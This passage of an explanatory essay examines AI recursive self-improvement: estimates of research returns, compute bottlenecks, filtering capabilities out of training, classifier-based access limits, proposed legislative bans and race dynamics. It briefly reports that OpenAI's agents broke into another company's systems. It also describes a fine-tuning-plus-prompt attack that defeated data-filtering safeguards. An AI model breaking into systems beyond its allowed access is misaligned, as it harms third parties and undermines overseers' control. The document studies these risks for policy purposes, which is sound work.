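When people carry out every suggestion themselves, they set the pace, so the last column of the table is the closest match to this case. That column is somewhat too pessimistic, because a better AI adviser makes each human test more useful, for instance by ruling out ideas that would fail.

If a fixed loop runs for weeks before people check the winners, their work can take up very little of the total time, and the loop can be as fast as any agent. But it speeds up only the parts of AI design that an evaluator can score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part becomes free, the total cost of training only halves, and the spurt ends.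 A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

An agent can automate work for which nobody has written a procedure, such as tracing an unexpected fault. This raises p and therefore the ceiling. But an agent that waits until morning for approval of each experiment loses as much time as a loop that does the same. Speed depends on how much people delegate and how often they stop the process to check it. An agent allows more delegation, which is also Gwern's economic reason for preferring agents.

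### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that, in natural logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research staff at leading laboratories by 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought made an influential earlier estimate in 2025, and Davidson returned to the question with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input by the number of published papers. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied computer chess, which has an unusually long record of progress. Tadepalli compares the figures.

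| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Several areas of AI software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

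Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether a fully automated process would speed up or slow down. The measurements are also crude. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work on computer vision. If outside research has grown more slowly than research inside the companies, as they think likely, counting it would raise r.

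Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. A more informative finding is that uncertainty about one input, the growth of efficiency, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Published estimates of that input differ by a factor of about ten.

All these values of r describe what would happen if research speed rose in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether it does yet. They took r to be about 1 and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those points have to double research output, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude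 3.7 Sonnet, the company's leading model in early 2025. If AI had no effect on research output then and quadruples it now, the gain is 9% per point, so doubling efficiency raises research output by a little under half.

The fourfold figure is the researchers' own estimate and is probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with a gain below the threshold, since AI can speed up its own development a good deal without making the process self-sustaining.

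Davidson and Houlden guess that if AI took over AI research entirely, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These are judgments about a process that nobody has observed.

### Is computing power the real limit?

The feedback model counts human and artificial researchers but leaves out the computers they use to test their ideas. Tadepalli calls computing power one of the biggest potential bottlenecks but does not model it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls it one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion. A million artificial researchers would produce many proposals, but if the number of experiments stayed the same, most proposals would go untested.

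Whether this stops progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behavior of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying far more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, each can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits overall progress.

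Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that halving the relative price of computing leads a company to use about six times as much of it per researcher. But leading models also grew enormously, so a test at close to full scale became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When they instead counted the number of such tests a company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions. A software explosion is possible under the first estimate, but under the second it would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved, so that even a fixed human staff could produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

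The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. In the second version, this amounts to assuming the number of full-scale tests never changed, and they say the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

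Ho and Whitfill worked out an intermediate case, in which adding researchers while computing stays fixed always helps, but by less and less. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing and use that share as computing's weight in producing results, which leaves one-third for researchers. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research input by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). This divides r by three, so their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Every other central value in the table would also drop below 1, except at the upper end of Eth and Davidson's range.

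One reply is that computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI. If progress needed computing and researchers in fixed proportions, a shortage of one should have halted it long ago. This is a good argument against a strict limit set by raw computing, but it is weaker if progress depends on the number of tests near full scale, which may not have grown much. Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also improve the leading model, so the number of tests a company can run at that level stays the same.

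A more promising way around the limit is to learn more from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicted the full-scale result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. This would be a one-time gain unless the predictions kept improving, which AI might make possible. Forecasting the results of experiments doesn't require taking actions, so a non-agentic system could help with this as well as an agent could.

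Even with plenty of computers, some steps have to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The feedback formula leaves out this waiting time, so it will exaggerate how fast the later doublings happen.

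### Tools that improved tools

People have long used tools to improve their tools, usually without explosive growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. The economist Robin Hanson used this pattern to argue against sudden takeoffs in blog posts from November 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

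Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

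Hanson's real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart led a skilled team that followed the plan for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in a technology that would change the world, but its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

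Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea.

A mouse and a text editor speed up typing and finding documents. If those tasks took 10% of the team's time, then by the speedup formula even perfect tools would have made the team only 1.11 times faster, because people still did all the thinking. AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, so p, the share of the team's time spent on tasks the tools speed up, is much larger. AI can also supply many of the small insights that Hanson thought only a community could provide. For example, the search that found the Lion optimizer was run inside one company and tried tens of thousands of programs.

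The comparison still holds to some extent. An AI company depends on outsiders for chips, data and many of its ideas, such as the residual connections in the Transformer, and none of these inputs speeds up just because the company's software does. Engelbart's case also resembles the advice arrangement more closely than it resembles an agent, since his tools helped people who still took every step themselves. A chatbot, unlike a mouse, does part of the thinking, but as long as a person has to run each test, r would have to be very high for progress even to come close to a steady pace.

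### Would a limit on rounds slow the process down?

Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. This limits the number of rounds, but not how much the tool improves in each one or how quickly. If every round doubles efficiency, ten rounds multiply it by 1,024. With full automation, r = 2 and a first round of six months, all ten take about 20 months, and the last takes eight days. People would therefore have the least time to examine the later versions, which would also differ more from the original.

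With r at 1.07, the same ten rounds would take about four years, and the tenth would still last four months. If computing for experiments is as tight a constraint as in Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, each round would take longer than the one before. The limit on rounds would then hardly affect the speed, because the process would already be slow. Developers cannot know in advance which case they are in.

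A compulsory pause does more to control speed. If people must examine each version for a month before the next round begins, each round takes at least a month, whatever r is. That still allows up to twelve doublings a year, so the length of the pause has to depend on how long a proper examination takes. The definition of a round also matters, since a single round could include a search through thousands of designs and a complete training run. Karnofsky's alternative, stopping at a set level of intelligence, avoids that problem but needs a reliable measurement, which METR could not obtain for GPT-5.6 Sol.

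A new language model currently takes months to build and test, which gives people time to inspect each successor. Faster training, one of the research's goals, would shorten that time. The owner can also remove any limit written into the software. If the system is set to stop after ten rounds of improvement, for example, the owner can start another ten with a much better tool.

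## Does an AI need the ability to improve AI in order to be useful?

A developer could avoid runaway improvement by never using AI to design AI, but would have to give up any valuable work that requires AI to improve AI. The developer also may not be able to guarantee that its systems are never used this way. If every generally useful system can also do AI research, anyone with access to one can use it for that.

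### Valuable work that involves no AI design

AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. Working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. Google DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold cannot write code, and it is non-agentic because a biologist supplies the sequence and decides what to do with the prediction.

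Diagnosing a patient requires no AI design either. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's system MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. At its most accurate setting, it was right 85.5% of the time. Physicians averaged about 20%, but they had to work without colleagues or reference books. In a further study that Microsoft published in October 2026, physicians could use reference materials, and MAI-DxO still did better. In mathematics and computer science, FunSearch found its record cap set and GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, and neither result involved designing an AI system.

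So AI can do valuable work without being able to improve AI. Karnofsky's stronger claim, that AI would become extremely useful *before* it could improve AI, fits AlphaFold well but general language models less well, because they began to speed up AI research around the time they became very useful elsewhere.

But all these systems came out of AI research, which AI increasingly speeds up. For example, TTT-Discover produced a faster kernel for an operation in AlphaFold. If someone wants a better diagnostic system soon, they therefore have a reason to want AI to help build it.

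METR's central estimates for Anthropic are that the rate of improvement is 1.9 times the earlier one and that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI's help, the rate would be roughly 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the earlier one, so a year of today's progress would take 1.9/1.18 years, or about 19 months. METR's alternative estimates of the rate, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, give 13 to 25 months. The delay would grow if AI's contribution kept rising, but the systems people already have would remain as useful as before.

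### Why the skills come together

AlphaFold can only predict the structures of molecules, so it could never design an optimizer. A general system is different, because AI research mostly requires general skills. Improving an optimizer takes linear algebra, programming, some statistics and the ability to interpret an experiment, all of which engineers in many other fields use. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a new way to multiply matrices and also sped up Gemini's training. People had to change only the starting program and the evaluator between the two tasks.

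Ordinary software engineering can also feed directly into AI development. According to a video for Anthropic's stock-market listing, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), moving to a new kind of chip had previously taken the company dozens of engineers and months. When it began using AMD's chips, Claude Mythos got Claude running on them in three days, with almost no human intervention, and ported or wrote nearly all the kernels. Moving a weather simulation to new chips would take much the same skills, but here the result was more computing power for AI.

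Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They looked for the fewest numbers per model that would reproduce the scores. One number, roughly the model's average across the tests, accounted for about 80% of the variation, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. The third mainly reflected programming skill, which therefore varied somewhat independently of the other skills.

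This shows how models differ when developers train them in the usual way, on similar text and code. A larger model with more training tends to do better at everything. It doesn't follow that a model deliberately trained without one skill would lack the others, just as a correlation between students' grades in French and chemistry doesn't mean that dropping French would make them worse at chemistry.

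A model can also be very useful in general but too weak at parts of AI research to take it over. In its September 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But nobody designed this gap in ability, and further training may close it. METR's later estimate was already close to a doubling, although METR did not attribute all of it to AI.

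### Leaving a skill out of training

The most direct evidence that developers can separate skills comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
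2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labeled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

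O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the safeguards the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

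Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew biology but not medicine, although the two subjects overlap heavily. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other sciences. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing. The effect was larger in bigger models, which is encouraging for using the method on leading models.

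### Could the same method work for AI design?

Neither study tested programming or AI research. By analogy, a developer could remove machine-learning papers, textbooks and training code from a model's training data but keep mathematics and other software. Machine learning may overlap with statistics as much as medicine does with biology, so Rathi and Radford's results give some reason to think the model would remain good at statistics.

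The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found would matter more here. Governments and scientists can try to keep detailed knowledge of biological weapons out of circulation, but anyone can download a machine-learning textbook and paste it into a prompt. A model that can program and do mathematics could probably learn a good deal from it. Some of the relevant knowledge is also hard to classify. The mathematics behind optimizers, for example, also helps people design aircraft wings and schedule trains. Removing all such knowledge would make the model worse at ordinary engineering.

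Removing all of an AI's programming ability would be more thorough but would reduce its usefulness far more. Software is one of the main uses of today's models, and agents do much of their other work by writing code. Code may also improve reasoning in general. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that adding code to the training data of small models raised their scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, compared with training on text alone. Leaving code out might therefore do little harm to a system that only answers medical questions, but a great deal to one meant to replace office work.

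The biology studies also assume that the developer wants the skill to be absent. The attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model. An AI company that changed its mind could train a filtered model on far more tokens than the attack used, or start again with the full dataset. Filtering can make it harder for outsiders to misuse a published model, but it does not prevent the company that made the model from adding the skill later.

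Removing an ability also has to happen before or during training. Rathi and Radford review attempts to remove abilities after training and conclude that this is extremely hard, because a little further training usually restores the ability.

### Restricting access instead

A company can also leave the skill in the model but block customers from using it. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. It used classifiers, smaller programs that read each prompt, to detect requests for help with frontier language-model development, such as building the infrastructure for large training runs or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was worried that the model would speed up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

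Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which suggests that a model can serve nearly all its users without helping to build its most advanced competitors. But one good answer about a training run might be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones, so the share of traffic may understate the value lost. Anthropic also kept the limits narrow to avoid affecting most AI research, so a researcher could presumably still ask how to improve an optimizer on a small network.

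At first, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic apologized and began visibly routing these requests to an older model. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the limits would also affect people developing AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Someone training a large model of proteins may ask the same technical questions as someone training a rival to Claude.

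Anthropic described a further trade-off when it explained the change, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible limit has to be more robust because people can probe it to find ways around it, while it could target a hidden limit more narrowly and make fewer mistakes. An accurate boundary around AI research is therefore harder to maintain once users can see it.

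Restricting customers also doesn't limit a company's own research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while denying it to others. He suggested that anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement should instead forbid the leading company to use its top model for such research and give everyone else access. Howard thought this would keep the frontier from advancing, though he doesn't want to slow it himself. His rule would slow the leader, but a rival could use the leader's model to overtake it.

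### Tool AI as a policy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has built a policy around useful non-agentic systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants governments to prevent that combination and developers to build "tool AI", which has at most two of the three. This is broader than Karnofsky's use of the term. AlphaFold qualifies because it is narrow and not autonomous, and a self-driving car could qualify because it is narrow.

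Aguirre's case is attractive only if tools can provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AI. AlphaFold is evidence that they can, and so is MAI-DxO to the extent that doctors can use it as an adviser. But his definition allows a tool to be both intelligent and general as long as it is not autonomous, and such a tool could still explain how to build an autonomous system.

His proposals include a legal cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model. The cap would apply to a successor however it was designed, whether with AI advice, by a fixed loop or by an agent. But AI-designed improvements let developers do more with the same number of operations. If efficiency kept growing at Tadepalli's estimate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, it would rise about a hundredfold in five years (e⁴·⁶ ≈ 99). That estimate mainly reflects the cost of running models, so it is only a rough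 guide to training, but it suggests that a fixed cap would gradually become less effective unless regulators kept lowering it.

### Banning the ability to improve AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress.

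The bill also prohibits any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions.

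The most detailed objection, the libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with one of these traits, even inside a company. Yet the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use, whether or not they had caused harm. Its criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

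Casar had partly addressed this concern two months earlier, when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. That answer works well for AlphaFold, which has none of the listed traits, but is less convincing for medical systems built on general language models. MAI-DxO, in the version that Nori and colleagues tested, was an outer loop that had such a model play a panel of doctors. If the underlying model can also greatly accelerate AI research, the ban would cover it even when hospitals use it only for diagnosis. The sponsors might accept this, since they want to pause advanced AI development. But the medical benefits would then depend on developers building strong medical models that lack the banned skill. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible at that level.

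Then in November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader act, which, according to Reason, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also planned a bill with a temporary ban on "recursive AI".

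### Would a ban cover advice and fixed loops?

A ban's reach depends heavily on its wording. The table applies three possible wordings to the three arrangements.

| What the law bans | Advice | Fixed loop | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, as in the act | Covered if the advice speeds research up greatly | Covered if the loop counts as an AI system | Covered if capable enough |
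| AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, Reason's description of recursive self-improvement | Probably not covered, because people do the building | Covered if each round produces a better AI that runs the next | Covered if it builds successors that do the same |
| AI that develops its successor fully autonomously, Anthropic's definition | Not covered | Probably not covered, because people write the procedure | Covered only if people no longer direct the work |

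The first wording does not mention agency. A chatbot and a coding agent may share the same weights, and if those weights can greatly accelerate research, it is unclear whether removing the agent's tools would make the system legal. The program that found the Lion optimizer automated a piece of AI research just by making random changes to code. It is hard to say whether a court would call that program an AI system, or whether finding one better optimizer counts as automating the "process" of research.

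The wording based on full autonomy would be much easier to satisfy, but it might achieve little. In the earlier example with r = 2, leaving 5% of the work to people delayed a 64-fold rise in efficiency by only four months, so a company could comply with the law without slowing down much.

A law could also regulate how people use a system rather than what it can do. For example, it might restrict the use of AI to design models above a certain size. This would leave medical and mathematical uses alone, but some restricted uses would be much easier to detect than others. A fixed loop that trains thousands of networks needs many processors and leaves records, while a researcher who asks a chatbot about an optimizer and then writes the code by hand leaves little trace outside the conversation.

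The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, worries that a backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans, and favors some preparation now. One bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. These measurements could help lawmakers define "greatly accelerate." But if the center took "autonomously" literally, it would miss improvements that people make using a chatbot's advice.

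## What pushes developers to use AI to build stronger AI?

Any limit on using AI to design AI has to counter the incentives of the companies it covers. In 2011 Tallinn asked whether rival owners would feel pressure to stop making their systems wait for people, and Karnofsky agreed that they would. In 2013 a report from the Future of Humanity Institute used a mathematical model to show how competition can lead every team to take risks they would all rather avoid.

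### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

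A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If A chose total safety, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. B would do so, because it gets nothing if A wins. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3. B could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. So A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

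Now let e be 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B's expected payoff from letting A win is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To beat A, B would need a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it no higher payoff. A therefore has no reason to lower its safety level further, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the teams have to choose blindly. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

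s = μ / (e·n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The table gives the chance of disaster in several races.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
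| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and more hostility always does. A larger μ makes it safer, because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on precautions.

Knowing the teams' capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take precautions without risking its lead. But if hostility is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly. When each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

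These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a system still in development can do harm too. Another is that there is one prize, but several companies now sell comparable models. A third is that safety always slows development. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a counterexample from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Training on human feedback was an advance in making AI behave as intended, and it was also key to the early AI assistants.

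The value of e may matter most. If a disaster means human extinction, a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success to be as bad as extinction. Few people would believe this on reflection, so the first two rows of the table probably overstate the pressure on teams that understand the risk.

### Three choices, three kinds of pressure

In the model, a unit of safety always buys a unit of speed. Real decisions have different exchange rates. Suppose a new practice adds a small amount g to a team's score and takes a small amount k off its safety. If the teams don't know their capabilities, the same reasoning as before implies that adopting it pays when

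g / k > μ / (s·e·n)

For two hostile teams with μ = 1 and a current safety level of 0.8, the practice has to add at least 0.625 units of speed for each unit of safety lost, compared with 0.25 units for five teams.

Using AI in research at all easily passes this test. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a better optimizer and then tests it gives up little safety. Even a company without rivals benefits, because it wants better products sooner, a motive that the model leaves out. On METR's central estimates, a company with rivals that gave up AI's help would need about seven extra months to match a year of their progress. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay, he says that greatly accelerating AI research is not the right collective choice, at least in the short term.

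Taking people out of the loop reduces safety, and the time it saves depends on how much work they still do. In the earlier example with r = 2, keeping 20% of the work for people nearly doubled the time needed for a 64-fold improvement, while keeping 5% added only four months. A company whose staff still do a fifth of the work is therefore under heavy pressure to automate more of it. Once people do only the last 5%, a company more than four months ahead could leave that work to them and still finish first. But customers are unlikely to reward the extra care, because outsiders can test a released model much more easily than they can check how carefully people reviewed the experiments behind it.

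Much of the pressure to move from a non-agentic system to an agent comes from customers, who pay more for finished work than for advice, as Gwern argued. Once a company has built an agent to sell, using it for research costs little extra. How much the agent speeds up research depends on the task. Where an evaluator can score the results, fixed loops such as AlphaEvolve have already produced useful gains, so a company might lose little speed by using them instead of agents. Giving up agents for debugging and data handling would slow it down far more. A rule that kept agents out of a few sensitive parts of AI design would therefore meet less resistance than a ban on using them in research at all.

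### Targets for automated researchers

OpenAI has made automating research an explicit goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant within a year and, by 2028, a system that needs no human help, which he called a "legitimate AI researcher" (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

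OpenAI declared the first target met on time, in September 2026, by its own definition and measurements, and gave March 2028 as the date for the second. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the second target as an automated researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. This is harder, and agents have so far been worst at choosing good questions, so meeting the first target on time is only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the second.

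In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) forecast at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He said he held this view reluctantly and doubted that society was ready.

OpenAI also has a defensive motive. Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Kahn calls this circular because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument could still be right if defenders gained more from each advance than attackers did. But any company can make the same argument about its competitors, so it doesn't give any of them a reason to stop.

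### What companies say about slowing down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). In June Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in the lead, and called for the option of a coordinated pause. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

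Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this pressure as a classic prisoner's dilemma. By July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition about it. The petition, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

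Even so, both companies have since slowed some work on their own. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. On November 30 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Hours later Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but he also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Short pauses are evidently feasible, but these examples are little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year.

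Investors have put enormous sums into continued AI progress. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, it had just taken in $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and filed a draft for a stock-market listing. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after it announced the November delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading and the delay was only six weeks, but investors clearly do not punish every cautious decision.

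### Is it really a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the AI race is partly a story its participants tell. If each side hurries because it believes the other is hurrying, the belief can become true. The race model allows for this because teams act on what they believe. Suppose there are only two hostile teams, but each believes there are five, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would choose if it knew there were two, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

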